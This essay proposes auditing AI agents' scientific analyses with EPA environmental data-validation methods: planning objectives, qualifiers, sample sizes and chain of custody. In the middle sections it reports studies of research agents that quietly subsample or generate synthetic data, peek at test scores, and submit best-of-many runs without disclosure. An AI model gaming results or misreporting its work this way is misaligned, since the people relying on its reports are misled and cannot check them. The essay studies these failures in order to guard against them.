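# Borrowing environmental data validation protocols to audit AI agents doing scientific analysis

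## How environmental data are checked, and what AI analysis has in common with them

In the United States, environmental regulators often decide whether to order a cleanup using measurements made by others. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the states therefore have rules for how these measurements are made and who reviews them. Someone writes a plan before sampling begins, people sign for each sample as it changes hands, and the laboratory runs test samples alongside the real ones. An outside chemist then reviews the results, and the project team decides whether they are good enough for the decision it has to make. "Data validation" strictly means the outside chemist's review, though people also use it loosely for the whole sequence.

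AI agents are systems built on a language model that plan steps, run code and use tools to finish a task. They now analyse scientific data and write up the results with little human involvement. Anyone who receives such a report is in a position similar to the regulator's, but it is not yet known whether the regulator's procedures would help. AI researchers have built checks that resemble the environmental ones, mostly without referring to them.

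### One groundwater sample

In an invented but ordinary case, a state has to decide whether benzene in the aquifer beneath a former fuel depot exceeds an action level of 5 micrograms per litre. If it does, the owner must clean up. The owner hires a consultant, who hires a laboratory.

Before visiting the site, the consultant writes a quality assurance project plan (QAPP), which describes how the project will collect, check and use its data. The plan starts from data quality objectives (DQOs), which state the decision to be made and the tolerable error rates. EPA recommends developing these objectives in seven planning steps. The plan then specifies the wells, the bottles, the laboratory method and the limits that each quality check has to meet. If the work is for EPA, the agency's quality assurance manager signs last. The project's quality manager has to be independent of the people generating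 the data. In the example in EPA's *Quality Assurance Project Plan Guidance* (2025), this means the manager neither collects samples nor writes code for the project. In a webinar for grantees, EPA (2025) said that its managers approve these plans before any information gathering begins, except in emergencies and police operations.

In the field, a technician fills the bottles, packs them on ice and starts the custody form, which records who holds the sample until the laboratory finishes with it. Some of the bottles are quality control (QC) samples, which are there only to reveal error. According to EPA, they measure the effect of errors but do not remove them. A blank is clean water that is handled the same way as the real samples, so any benzene in it came from the bottles, the truck or the laboratory. A spike is a portion of real sample to which the laboratory adds a known amount of benzene,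 and the share it recovers shows whether the method reads high or low in this water. A duplicate is a second sample from the same well, and the gap between the two results indicates precision. A calibration standard is a solution of known concentration that the laboratory measures periodically to see whether the instrument has drifted.

The laboratory reports 4.6 micrograms per litre for the sample and 5.2 for its duplicate, which was labelled differently so that the staff could not identify it. The two results differ by 12 percent of their mean, which is within the plan's limit. The blank is clean and the calibration passes. For the spike, the laboratory added 25 micrograms per litre to a portion of the sample and measured 20.1, so the recovery is (20.1 − 4.6) / 25, or 62 percent, below the plan's minimum of 70. The laboratory flags the result and sends a data package containing the results,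 QC records and instrument outputs.

Review starts with verification, which checks that the data are complete and meet the stated requirements. The reviewer confirms that the data cover all the wells, that the custody forms match the sample list, and that the laboratory ran the QC samples the plan called for and flagged any that failed. Software can do a good part of this. *Analytical Data Quality Review*, a fact sheet from the Interstate Technology and Regulatory Council (ITRC), a coalition led by state regulators, advises verifying the data as early as possible, while someone can still correct the errors.

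Validation comes next. A reviewer, generally someone who neither produced the data nor will use them, goes through the package result by result, decides how far each one meets the criteria of the method and the project, and marks those that fall short. How deep the reviewer digs depends on the validation stage that the project has chosen. The laboratory's flag records only that a spike missed its limit. The validator has to decide what the miss means for the benzene result, and may decide that it means nothing. The marks are letter codes called qualifiers, and four of them are common:

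- **U**: the laboratory looked for the substance and did not detect it. The number beside the letter is a detection or quantitation limit and says nothing more about how much is there.
- **J**: the substance is present, and the number is approximate.
- **UJ**: the laboratory did not detect the substance, and the limit is itself an estimate.
- **R**: rejected. The QC failures are serious enough to make the result unusable, and the substance may or may not be there.

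The depot's result becomes 4.6 J, with a reason code for the spike and a note that the result is probably biased low. Practice differs among validators working for the US Department of Defense, who recommend exclusion with a provisional X and leave the final rejection to the project team. According to ITRC, validation "cannot change the quality of an analytical data set, it only defines it."

The last step is the usability assessment, in which the project team judges whether the checked data can support the decision. The benzene result of 4.6 is below the limit of 5, but the duplicate is above it, and if the water suppressed the benzene in the sample as much as it suppressed the spike, the true concentration is nearer 7.4. ITRC warns that an estimated result close to an action level may be too uncertain to settle compliance without other evidence, so the team will probably sample the well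 again. They would not need to if the same flawed run had produced 0.3 J or 300 J, because both are far from the limit.

One number takes all this work partly because the regulator was not at the well. EPA's quality program covers contractors, universities, volunteers and regulated companies, and a regulated company may have to pay for problems the data reveal. Repeating the measurement requires another field trip and another laboratory bill, and it tests different water, because samples have maximum holding times and the water in an aquifer changes. The regulator may also have to defend the number against a hostile expert in court. EPA asks for more documentation where a project faces challenge or litigation, and notes that projects may specify custody procedures when the data could become evidence. The program's stated aim is data "of known and documented quality", which is a more modest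 goal than accuracy, so a rough number can be accepted if its documentation shows how rough it is.

### One AI analysis

Agents already do this kind of work on environmental data. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Reproducible Human-in-the-Loop Environmental Health Research* (2026) describes a case study in which an agent filtered large administrative datasets, merged them with independent sources, made maps and ran a cluster analysis. It concludes that agents are fully capable of such everyday workflows, but that nobody should accept their outputs without checking them.

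The depot example shows why. Suppose the consultant gives an agent ten years of monitoring records and asks whether benzene is falling. The agent finds the table, writes a script, hits an error, rewrites the script, runs it and drafts a report with a chart. It leaves behind a workspace, which is the folder containing the data, code, logs, result files and report. The state's project manager receives the report, which gives the fall in benzene at one well as 90 percent.

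A laboratory has tested a well for benzene and never detected it. Ten years ago its instrument could not detect benzene below 10 micrograms per litre, so the result was recorded as 10 U, where U means "not detected". A newer instrument now gives 1 U. A script that reads the numbers but ignores the letters will calculate a 90 percent decline in a contaminant that may never have been there. The code runs without errors and the chart correctly plots the numbers it was given, so someone who reads only the report cannot detect the mistake.

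Running the script again does not help, because it will return 90 percent every time. *From FAIR to AWARE* (2026), a proposal for preparing Earth-science data for AI agents, makes the general point that a faithfully repeated analysis "reproduces its own bugs." It proposes that journals require agent-run studies to include both provenance, the record of the data, code and run that produced a reported number, and a validation report showing that the computation respected physical constraints. It also proposes screening an agent's code before it runs, both for mistakes similar to the one at the depot, such as including undecoded missing-value codes in an average, and for "results" that were typed in instead of computed.

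Qualifiers can also disappear on the way into a report. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), which describes a system for AI-assisted research, reports a test of AI auditors on 50 claims from each of three research agents. In one example, a report had dropped a warning that the same validation set was used both to choose a model and for its final evaluation, which tends to make the model look better than it is. All three auditors missed the omission. It resembles dropping the J qualifier from an environmental result, although *DiscoveryAgent* does not make that comparison.

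Readers of an AI agent's analysis are in a position partly like the regulator's. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) describes agents that make thousands of decisions without human involvement, and asks whether anyone can see what happened, who is responsible and whether others can verify the results. A regulator would have the same three concerns about a laboratory report. However, the regulator cannot retake a sample from last March, while a reader who has the whole workspace can often rerun an analysis easily. The expensive part is still review by someone who knows that 10 U does not mean a measured value of 10. Most research reports are also unlikely to end up in court, although an agent's analysis of the depot could well do so.

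### What scientists want to check

*Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, published by the nonprofit AI institute Ai2 on 25 November 2026, reports on interviews with 17 scientists from the natural, applied and social sciences. Many liked the idea of handing over slow work such as processing large datasets, writing code and documenting procedures. Several said they check an AI system's answers against the original publications rather than rely on its summaries. They worried about confident answers that contain small inaccuracies, and about tools that fetch only the studies favouring a preferred hypothesis.

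Ai2 concludes from this that checking the final answer is not enough. Researchers may also need to know which sources an agent left out, whether it followed the method they asked for and what information it looked at. Ai2 sorts these concerns into five dimensions of trust (validation, privacy, objectivity, accountability and transparency) and argues that even a technically correct result may be unfit for scientific use if nobody can inspect how the agent produced it.

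An environmental chemist would recognize most of these problems. Checking whether the agent followed the requested method is a form of verification. A result that nobody can inspect is like a laboratory report without the instrument data, which reviewers can't recalculate. Omitted sources are harder to detect because a literature search usually starts without a list of the sources it should include. A QAPP lists the planned samples, so reviewers can see when one is missing.

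The sample was seventeen people from a network Ai2 had built through earlier survey work, so it can show what kinds of concern exist but not how common each one is. Ai2 also develops its own AI tools for science. It suggests tests that would catch some of these failures, such as checking whether a coding agent opens files outside its authorised scope, but describes them as proposals that still need to be developed and tried with scientists.

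### EPA's rules in 2026, and who has made the comparison before

EPA's *Environmental Information Quality Policy* (2024) is the top-level document in the agency's current quality rules. Under it, EPA's *Quality Assurance Project Plan Standard* (2024) requires an approved quality assurance project plan (QAPP) for all work by or for the agency that involves environmental information, and sets the plan's minimum contents. Guidance from October 2025 explains how to write a QAPP and replaces a version from December 2002. Those covered by the standard must follow it, but the guidance is optional.

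The 104-page guidance covers code but does not mention AI. EPA counts calculations, analyses and model outputs as environmental information, lists scripts and test runs among the things a data package might include, and wants reviewers to look at records of code review and testing. On a plain reading, an agent that analyses monitoring data for EPA is producing environmental information, so the work needs an approved plan like any other. The guidance does not specify what a reviewer should ask when an agent wrote the code.

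Elsewhere the agency treats AI mainly as something it uses. *Implementation of Gold Standard Science* (2026), EPA's progress report under a May 2025 presidential order on research standards, lists updates to three policies on the competence of organisations that generate environmental measurements. It covers AI under technology, listing a compliance plan for responsible use, an inventory of the agency's AI applications and a pilot that tracks farming practices around Chesapeake Bay from satellite data. EPA seems to have issued no rule on AI in quality plans.

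Applying environmental data review to AI agents is therefore a proposal, and nobody appears to have worked it out in print, though the search for such work was limited. The closest thing to a precedent is a September 2025 project proposal, first drafted with Microsoft's Copilot according to its own disclosure, in which ITRC (2025) suggested a team on AI in environmental work. ITRC wanted agencies to document AI methods well enough for reviewers to apply qualifiers and usability assessments to them. It expected some existing practices to carry over to AI outputs but did not explain how. The proposal covers the management of environmental data, which is narrower than scientific work by AI agents in general. ITRC hoped to start in January 2026, but according to *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Environmental Protection* (2026), a report from ECOS, the association of state environmental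 agencies, the team was due to begin in June.

Other fields have moved in the same direction. *VITAL* (2026) is a framework for validating AI agents in drug development, based partly on interviews with eighteen specialists. *LAP* (2026), a protocol for automated laboratories, uses the term "chain of custody" for physical samples that pass between instruments. Neither provides a full sequence of review for an agent's data, code and report. Such a sequence is needed, because *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, found much less evidence on auditing their work than on whether they complete their tasks.

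## Setting the decision before the analysis: EPA's data quality objectives process

Environmental review starts before any data exist. In the depot example, the consultant began the QAPP with data quality objectives (DQOs). EPA's *Guidance on Systematic Planning Using the Data Quality Objectives Process* (QA/G-4, 2006) explains how to develop them in seven steps. The guidance is optional, but EPA recommends the process to anyone who will use data to choose between two alternatives or to estimate a level of contamination.

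EPA's main argument for planning first is that data collected without a plan often fail to meet a project's needs. AI agents add another reason, because an agent can analyse one dataset in dozens of ways within an hour. If nobody has fixed the question beforehand, it can report whichever analysis gave the most interesting answer.

### Seven steps for one soil plot

Suppose a city wants to turn half an acre of former scrapyard into a playground. The soil contains lead, and the action level in this invented case is 100 milligrams per kilogram (mg/kg). The city would go through the steps like this:

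1. State the problem. The city puts together a planning team that includes the people who will use the data, a chemist and someone who knows statistics. They agree on a budget and a deadline, and describe where the lead came from, where it probably is now and who might swallow it. EPA warns that mistakes in this description carry through all the later steps.
2. Identify the goal of the study. The question is whether the average lead concentration exceeds 100 mg/kg. If it does, the city will remove the topsoil, and if not, it will leave the soil alone.
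3. Identify the information inputs. The team needs a laboratory method that can detect lead well below 100 mg/kg. It also needs a rough idea of how much the concentration varies across the plot, perhaps from a small pilot study.
4. Define the boundaries. The study covers the top 15 centimetres of soil inside the fence, and one decision applies to the whole plot. Without this step, someone could later average in the clean verge outside the fence and bring the mean below 100.
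5. Develop the analytic approach. The team chooses the mean rather than the median or a percentile, and writes an "if, then, else" rule: if the true mean exceeds 100 mg/kg, remove the top 15 centimetres, else leave the soil. Nobody will ever know the true mean. EPA has teams write the rule as if they did, because it makes them work out what they need to know.
6. Specify performance criteria. Real samples give only an estimate of the mean, so the team decides how often it can accept being wrong.
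7. Develop the plan for obtaining data. The team looks for the cheapest sampling design that meets the criteria. If even that costs too much, it goes back to step 6, and EPA expects this to happen several times.

### The two errors and the gray region

Step 6 uses a hypothesis test, which starts from a null hypothesis that EPA calls the baseline condition. The baseline is rejected only if the data would be very unlikely if it were true. The city's baseline is that the plot is contaminated, with a true mean of 100 mg/kg or more, so the samples have to show that the soil is clean.

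The city can make two mistakes. A false rejection, or Type I error, means rejecting a baseline that is true, which here means letting children play on contaminated soil. Its probability is written α. A false acceptance, or Type II error, means keeping a baseline that is false, which here means digging up clean soil. Its probability is written β. If the baseline were instead that the plot is clean, the two names would swap. Where no regulation prescribes the baseline, EPA advises choosing it based on which mistake would do more harm.

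No affordable number of samples can distinguish a plot at 99 mg/kg from one at 100. The team therefore picks a lower value, say 80, and accepts that if the true mean lies between 80 and 100, the city will quite often dig up soil that was technically clean. EPA calls this range the gray region, where the decision is "too close to call" and the consequences of a wrong decision are relatively minor. This tolerance applies only to needless digging, so if the true mean is 100 or higher, the limit on leaving contaminated soil in place still holds.

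EPA suggests starting with a limit of 1 percent for both errors and relaxing it only for documented reasons. It also mentions separate soil screening guidance that starts from 5 percent for false rejection and 20 percent for false acceptance. The limits can be stricter further from the action level. In an EPA example with the same baseline and an action level of 100 ppm (100 mg/kg), the tolerable chance of a false rejection falls from 10 percent at 100 ppm to 1 percent at 140 ppm.

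### How many samples the city needs

An appendix to QA/G-4 derives a sample-size formula for comparing the mean of a normal distribution with an action level. The usual formula for this test is:

n = (z(1−α) + z(1−β))² σ²/Δ² + 0.5 z(1−α)²

Here n is the number of samples, σ is the standard deviation of lead concentrations across the plot, and Δ is the width of the gray region. z(p) is the value below which a fraction p of a standard normal distribution lies, so z(0.95) is 1.645 and z(0.80) is 0.842.

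The first term of the formula comes from limiting both kinds of error. The average of n random samples has a standard error of σ/√n. To hold the false rejection rate to α, the city can call the plot clean only if the average is at least z(1−α) standard errors below 100. To hold the false acceptance rate to β for a plot whose true mean is 80, the cut-off must also be at least z(1−β) standard errors above 80. Both distances must fit in the gray region, so Δ = (z(1−α) + z(1−β)) σ/√n, and solving for n gives the first term. The second term adds a sample or two because the city has to estimate σ from the same data.

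With σ = 40, Δ = 20, α = 0.05 and β = 0.20, the first term is 24.7 and the second is 1.4. The total of 26.1 rounds up to 27 samples. Other choices give very different numbers:

| Gray region (mg/kg) | Δ | σ | α | β | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 to 100 | 20 | 40 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 27 |
| 90 to 100 | 10 | 40 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 101 |
| 80 to 100 | 20 | 40 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 90 |
| 80 to 100 | 20 | 60 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 57 |

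Halving the gray region almost quadruples the number of samples needed. In the last row, the pilot study underestimates the variation, so the city takes 27 samples when it needs 57.

With 27 samples, the measured average must be below about 87 mg/kg for the city to leave the soil in place. An average of 92 mg/kg leads to a cleanup even though it is below the action level. Whoever pays for the cleanup will probably object, and the rule is much easier to defend if they agreed to it before seeing the result.

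The formula accounts only for random scatter. If the technician samples only the easy-to-reach corner, a hundred more samples from there will not remove the bias. EPA likewise says that the error limits rely on keeping bias to a minimum.

### What an agent's plan has to fix

Suppose a county health department gives an agent well tests and medical records for 20,000 residents, and asks whether arsenic in well water predicts type 2 diabetes. If it does, the county will subsidise water filters. EPA did not write its seven steps for AI agents, so applying them here is a proposal. The nearest established practice in science is preregistration, in which researchers file a dated analysis plan before seeing the results. There seems to be no published test of whether preregistration makes agents' analyses more reliable.

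The first five steps need little change. The county has a question, two possible actions, a population and a period, and it can write an "if, then, else" rule. It also has to choose a baseline. Scientists nearly always start from "no association", but under EPA's advice the county would first consider whether needless filters or untreated wells would do more harm.

Step 6 changes more, because the data already exist and the county cannot get more. EPA distinguishes performance criteria for new data from acceptance criteria for existing data. With existing data, the team can start from the number of samples and solve for the width of the gray region. If the city had inherited 15 old soil samples and could take no more, the same error rates would require a gray region about 27 mg/kg wide instead of 20. The same reasoning applies to the county, though it needs a different formula because it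 is not comparing one mean with a fixed limit. If the smallest increase in diabetes that the records can reliably detect is larger than the increase that would justify filters, a finding of "no association" should not be enough to rule filters out.

Agents do not reliably make this check themselves. *Autonomous Research Agents* points out that agents now compute p-values routinely, but that nothing comparable decides whether the test is appropriate, has enough data behind it or allows for the number of tests. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true.)

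At a minimum, the county's plan should cover the following:

| Item | What the plan might say |
|---|---|
| Outcome | A diabetes diagnosis in the medical record by the end of 2025, not a blood sugar reading |
| Exclusions | Leave out people who have used their well for less than five years |
| Covariates | Adjust for age, sex, income, smoking and body mass index |
| Stopping rule | Analyse once, after the last records arrive |
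| Attempts | One main analysis and two alternatives, all reported, counted across every run of the agent |

Three defensible definitions of diabetes, four exclusion rules and five sets of covariates give the agent 60 analyses to choose from. When to stop also matters, because data often arrive in batches. If an analyst tests at the 5 percent level after each of five equal batches and stops at the first significant result, the chance of a false positive is about 14 percent when there is no real effect.

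Counting attempts requires a definition of "attempt", because agents rerun code all the time. Fixing a script that crashed before producing an estimate is not a new attempt, but changing the exclusions after seeing an estimate is. Each run of the agent also has to count, since a person could run it ten times and keep the report they liked best.

Leaving choices to the agent can cause problems even if it doesn't favor a particular answer. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two open-source systems that carry out machine-learning research, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They offered each system two equally valid measures of accuracy. Agent Laboratory used only the first measure listed in all 20 runs, but when the order was reversed, it used both in 17 of 20. The AI Scientist v2 often used neither and reported other measures instead.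 Luo and colleagues found no sign that the systems were choosing whichever measure gave better results, but a reader still could not predict which measure a system would report.

Exclusions caused more serious problems. Both systems sometimes used only part of the supplied data, or generated a synthetic dataset, without saying so in the paper. Luo and colleagues had deliberately mislabelled some of the data, so a system using it as supplied could not be expected to score above 70 or 80 percent. Four runs of The AI Scientist v2 reported between 97 and 100 percent. The system had subsampled the data or generated its own, apparently because that was quicker. A reviewer could have compared the code with a plan that said "use all 10,000 test items", though the plan would not have prevented the problem.

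### Twenty analyses of pure noise

The number of attempts matters because each one is another chance of a false positive. Suppose arsenic is unrelated to diabetes, and the agent runs 20 independent analyses, each with a 5 percent chance of a false positive. The chance that all 20 correctly find nothing is 0.95^20, or about 36 percent, so the chance of at least one false positive is about 64 percent. With 60 independent analyses, it would be about 95 percent.

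An agent's analyses of one dataset are not independent. They use mostly the same people and variables, so their false positives tend to occur together, which lowers the chance of getting at least one. If all 20 analyses were identical, that chance would be 5 percent, the same as for a single analysis. For 20 two-sided tests with normally distributed test statistics, it is about 42 percent if each pair correlates at 0.5 and about 15 percent if each pair correlates at 0.9. The 64 percent is the worst case for tests of this kind, but even 15 percent is three times the stated error rate.

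EPA covers the same problem for sites with many plots. A team can control the chance of a wrong decision on each plot or the chance of at least one wrong decision anywhere on the site, and the second needs a statistical correction. The simplest correction divides the 5 percent by the number of tests, so with 20 tests each one has to meet a 0.25 percent threshold. This is too strict if the tests are highly correlated, and an auditor can't apply it if the agent ran 20 analyses but reported only one.

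### Choosing the best run

Research systems sometimes select results this way. In machine learning, researchers train a model on one part of the data, compare versions on a second part (the validation set), and keep a third part (the test set) for a single final evaluation. If they choose the version with the best test score, that score will be partly luck.

Both systems that Luo and colleagues tested have an automated selector that has access to the test scores when it decides which experiment to build on or report. To find out whether the scores influenced its choices, they took 20 research projects with five candidate experiments each. At first, the candidates ranked in the same order on test scores as on training and validation results. They then reversed the order of the test scores and changed nothing else. A selector that did not use test scores would have kept choosing the same candidates.

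Both systems chose the top-ranked candidate less often after the reversal. Agent Laboratory's rate fell from 78.5 percent of trials to 43.5 percent, and The AI Scientist v2's fell from 82 percent to 31.5 percent. The AI Scientist v2 also chose the bottom-ranked candidate in 49 percent of trials, which it had never done before the reversal. The flaw is in the systems' design, and a developer could fix it by hiding the test scores. Both systems ran on models from 2025 or earlier, which are now well out of date.

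Newer agents still select their best results, though. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani et al., 2026) summarises InnovationEval, Owen's study of whether AI can automate AI research, published at the research group Epoch AI in October 2026. The agents ran many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. They disclosed this only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts show that they were aware of it. Little of the claimed improvement remained without the selection that fell outside the task's scope.

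Picking the best of several near-identical runs can create an apparent improvement where there is none. If random starting values make a model's accuracy vary between runs with a standard deviation of half a percentage point, the best of 20 runs will on average be about 0.9 points above the mean. Picking the best run separately for each dataset inflates every result by a similar amount, so averaging over the datasets does not remove the error. A plan could allow 20 runs as long as the agent reports their average or chooses one by its validation score.

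A reader is unlikely to notice this kind of selection in the finished paper. Luo and colleagues gave an AI auditor 200 projects, half of them with post-hoc selection. Given only the papers, it flagged 32 percent of the affected projects and 25 percent of the clean ones, which is not much better than guessing. When it also had the logs and code, it flagged 67 percent and 27 percent, respectively. A limit on attempts is therefore hard to enforce unless the agent provides its logs, and even then this auditor missed a third of the affected projects.

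### Two agents, one dataset and two conclusions

In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) show how easily an agent can arrive at the answer someone wants. They used the 2017–2018 round of NHANES, a US government health survey, to ask whether people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer symptoms of depression. The survey measures symptoms with a questionnaire scored from 0 to 27. Two agents built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex received the same files but opposite goals. Agent A was to find that higher vitamin D goes with fewer symptoms, and agent B was to find no association. Both were told to make defensible choices and not to fabricate outcomes.

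Agent A found that symptoms were 0.045 points lower for every 10 nanomoles per litre (nmol/L) of vitamin D, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.023 to 0.068 points lower and a p-value of 0.0006. Agent B found that symptoms were 0.0005 points higher for every 1 nmol/L, with an interval from 0.0050 points lower to 0.0060 points higher and a p-value of 0.855. Fa and Culjak conclude that small, defensible choices can produce conflicting results.

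The results conflict less than they seem to. In agent A's units, agent B's estimate is +0.005 points, with an interval from −0.050 to +0.060, which includes agent A's estimate of −0.045. Agent B's analysis was too imprecise to detect an association as small as agent A's, so it did not show that there is no association.

A gray region would have helped here. Suppose the plan had treated differences of less than one point, between people whose vitamin D levels differ by 50 nmol/L, as too small to act on. The largest difference in agent A's interval is 0.34 points, and the largest in agent B's is 0.30, so both agents would have decided to do nothing. They appear to disagree because one result is statistically significant and the other is not, and neither prompt specified how large an effect would matter.

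The demonstration also shows that a plan can itself be slanted. Each prompt was already nearly a plan, and preregistering it would not have made the results less slanted. Agent A had to use the survey's sampling weights and adjust for a long list of covariates, including income, education and smoking. Agent B had to ignore the survey design, restrict the sample and adjust for little more than age and sex. Both prompts also allowed one more specification if the first result was unwelcome. Two independent tries raise a 5 percent false-positive rate to almost 10 percent.

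A plan therefore needs a reviewer who does not care what the answer is. EPA's quality assurance manager has that role when signing a QAPP. An epidemiologist in that role would probably have rejected agent B's main analysis, because NHANES oversamples some groups and an unweighted analysis does not describe the US population. Fa and Culjak call their experiment a toy and report one result from each agent, so the experiment shows that agents can do this but not how often they would.

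### Whether a plan blocks exploration

The usual complaint about fixed plans is that they prevent discoveries. Nobody can preregister a pattern they have not thought of, and much of an agent's value comes from trying analyses a person would not have time for. If the county's agent noticed that diabetes was concentrated around one well field, it would be a mistake to ignore that just because the plan mentioned only arsenic.

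A plan need not forbid other analyses. The agent can run any number of them, provided that its report separates the planned analysis from the exploratory ones and states how many exploratory ones it ran. EPA's process is similarly flexible. Teams can return to earlier steps when they learn something new, and they can start with preliminary decisions that need little planning, keeping the strict criteria for the final ones.

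With 20,000 records, the county could go further and withhold half of them from the agent. The agent would explore the other half freely, write a plan for testing whatever it found, and run that test once on the withheld half. However, confidence intervals from half the data would be about 1.4 times as wide as those from all of it.

This seems a good answer for data that the agent has never seen. It works less well for a public dataset such as NHANES, because the model may have read published analyses of it during training. If so, knowledge of the results can shape even a plan written before the agent opens the files, and locking away half the records does not change that. Labels can also get lost, as the warning did in the *DiscoveryAgent* example. Someone has to check that the word "exploratory" is still in the summary, where most people will read the result.

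### Whether refutation matters more than planning

Fa and Culjak put more weight on attempts to prove a result wrong than on plans. They compare data analysis with software, where tests can expose a faulty program, so each round of a coding agent's work rules out some wrong answers. An agent that reanalyses the same survey has nothing similar to test against, and each new model adds another plausible explanation. Ruling explanations out would take new evidence, ideally from an experiment. Until that exists, they would treat an agent's findings in empirical science as hypotheses.

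One proposal for studies without experiments is that every claim come with a serious attempt to refute it. Researchers have long known that they should do this, but they preferred to spend the time on their next paper. If an agent can produce an analysis with little effort, it can also produce the attempted refutation, so lack of time is no longer an excuse. Under the same proposal, publishers would require a runnable analysis package and encourage reviewers to test it with their own agents.

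They cite POPPER, a system presented by Huang and colleagues in 2025 that already does part of this. It designs a series of tests that could falsify a hypothesis and combines the results as e-values. An e-value measures evidence against the null hypothesis and averages at most 1 if that hypothesis is true. A tester can multiply the e-values from successive, properly constructed tests and stop at any time, and the chance that the product ever reaches 20 under the null hypothesis is at most 5 percent. This solves the stopping problem without fixing the number of tests in advance. In one comparison, POPPER validated hypotheses about as well as PhD-level bioinformaticians in a fraction of the time. However, it only reanalyses existing databases, and it can still mistake a significant association for evidence of a biological mechanism.

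The strongest case for refutation is that it can catch errors a plan doesn't prevent. A plan stops an agent from changing the analysis after seeing the answer, but it doesn't protect against a confounder that everyone overlooked. If people with arsenic in their wells are also poorer and live further from a doctor, an agent that follows its plan faithfully may confirm an association that has nothing to do with arsenic. A hostile reviewer might well think of poverty and distance as alternative explanations.

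But refutation needs a plan for the same reason analysis does. An agent can run 30 weak tests of its own result and report only the ten that the result passed. It can also decide afterwards that a failed test was unfair. Someone has to specify in advance which tests count and what result would refute the claim. The city's soil test already combines planning with refutation, because it assumes that the plot is contaminated unless the data show otherwise.

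The county should probably write its refutation tests into the plan next to the main analysis. One test could check whether arsenic also "predicts" traffic injuries, which it has no obvious way of causing. If it does, the records probably reflect something about rural life, such as longer drives and fewer clinics, and the county should not buy filters based on the diabetes result.

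## Chain of custody for samples and for computed numbers

A plan can't guarantee that a reported number came from the right sample or file. Environmental regulators protect the link between a number and its sample with chain of custody, an unbroken record of who held the sample, when, and under what security. Computed numbers need a similar record, but it has to contain different information because files differ from physical samples.

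### From the well to the laboratory

Suppose the consultant at the fuel depot follows the rules of EPA's Contract Laboratory Program, which analyses samples for Superfund, the federal program for cleaning up hazardous waste sites. Under EPA's *Sampler's Guide* (2020), a bottle is in custody if the technician is holding it, can see it after having held it, has sealed or locked it up to prevent tampering, or has put it in a secured area. A bottle in a locked truck is therefore in custody. If the technician leaves it on the tailgate and goes to lunch, custody is broken even if nobody touches it.

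Each bottle gets a label with at least a sample number. *Sample and Evidence Management* (Little, 2024), the procedure for EPA's field investigators in the southeastern states, also calls for the project number, sampling point, date and time, and analyses needed, all in waterproof ink. The site's name and address must not appear on anything sent to a contract laboratory, so the chemist does not know whose site the sample came from.

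The technician packs the bottles in a cooler and puts a custody seal across the opening, a signed and dated sticker that breaks if anyone lifts the lid. The custody form goes inside the lid and lists every sample in the cooler. Whenever the samples change hands, the person giving them up and the person receiving them both sign the form and write the date and time.

Unlike others who handle the samples, couriers do not sign the custody form. They carry the cooler overnight, and the "received by" box stays blank until the laboratory fills it in. Until then, the evidence of custody consists of the unbroken seal and the courier's tracking number.

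Mistakes in the field logbook have to stay legible, so the technician draws a single line through the error, adds the correct entry, and initials and dates the change. If the mistake is on a custody form printed from EPA's software and the samples haven't shipped, EPA instead tells samplers to correct the entry in the software, print a new form and discard the old one.

At the laboratory, an employee called the sample custodian checks what has arrived and records its condition on the form. EPA's current laboratory contract (EPA, 2026) requires the custodian to measure the cooler's temperature before unpacking it. For water that the laboratory will test for benzene, 6°C or less is acceptable. Between 6 and 10°C, the laboratory notes the problem and carries on, and above 10°C it has to ask for instructions. It must also call EPA's support contractor immediately if the custody form is missing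 or does not match the bottles, and then record the problem and how it was resolved.

### When a link is missing

If a water sample's custody record has a gap, the laboratory can still measure the benzene in it accurately, but nobody can show that the sample came from the well it is attributed to.

The response depends on the gap. If the technician left the form at the depot, a phone call and a note in the file may be enough. For improperly collected, preserved or shipped samples, an older procedure from EPA's mid-Atlantic laboratory lets whoever requested the analysis either sample again or accept results with qualifiers. The current contract makes custody part of the required performance. EPA can order the laboratory to reanalyse noncompliant samples at the laboratory's expense instead of rejecting the data, but reanalysis doesn't help if the doubt is about where the bottle came from.

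Little sets a stricter standard for samples that arrive from outside, which investigators should not accept unless someone can establish their custody and document acceptable collection methods. In court, the other side's expert can easily attack a gap in custody, and EPA warns that data from badly followed procedures "may not be legally defensible."

*ASTM D4840-99*, a guide from the standards body ASTM International, calls custody procedures a necessary element in supporting data in a legal or regulatory dispute, but does not treat custody documents alone as enough. A form can be complete but false, as some were at the Hunters Point shipyard in San Francisco.

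### A custody record for one number

EPA already applies the idea to data. Its online custody course teaches people to document where both samples and data are, from collection until someone reports the results. Extending this to each number in an AI agent's report is a proposal, and the record might look like this for the agent's claim that benzene at one well fell by 90 percent:

| Item | Entry |
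|---|---|
| Input file | `depot_wells.csv`, rows 31 and 412, with the file's hash |
| Code version | `trend.py`, with the identifier of the exact saved version |
| Model version | The full name and release of the language model, and its settings |
| Run identifier | Run 147, started at 14:05 on 2 November 2026 |
| Output | `trends.csv`, line 12 |
| Place in the report | Page 3, second paragraph |
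| Later edits | The consultant deleted "apparent" before "fall" on 4 November |

A chemist at the state agency can follow this record back from page 3 to line 12, then to the two input rows. The rows contain 10 U and 1 U, the two "not detected" results that produced the apparent decline. The chemist still has to find the error, but only has to check two rows instead of ten years of data. The record would also help with misattribution, where a report attributes a real number to the wrong run.

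The model version matters more when the model produced the number itself, for example by reading a value off a scanned chart, than when a script computed it. Anyone can rerun the script without the model. A number the model produced itself may not be reproducible, because the developer may since have changed or withdrawn the model, and even the same model can give a different answer the second time.

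Possession also matters less for files than for sample bottles, because any identical copy of a file is as good as the original. A bottle's custody record tracks who holds it, since it can be in only one place, whereas a file's record uses a hash to establish that a copy is identical to the original.

### What a hash proves

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string. SHA-256, a common one, produces 64 characters, and changing a single digit in the file produces a completely different string. There are about 10^77 possible strings, so two different files will practically never match by accident. If the state's project manager hashes `depot_wells.csv` and gets the string in the record, the manager has the same file that someone hashed earlier.

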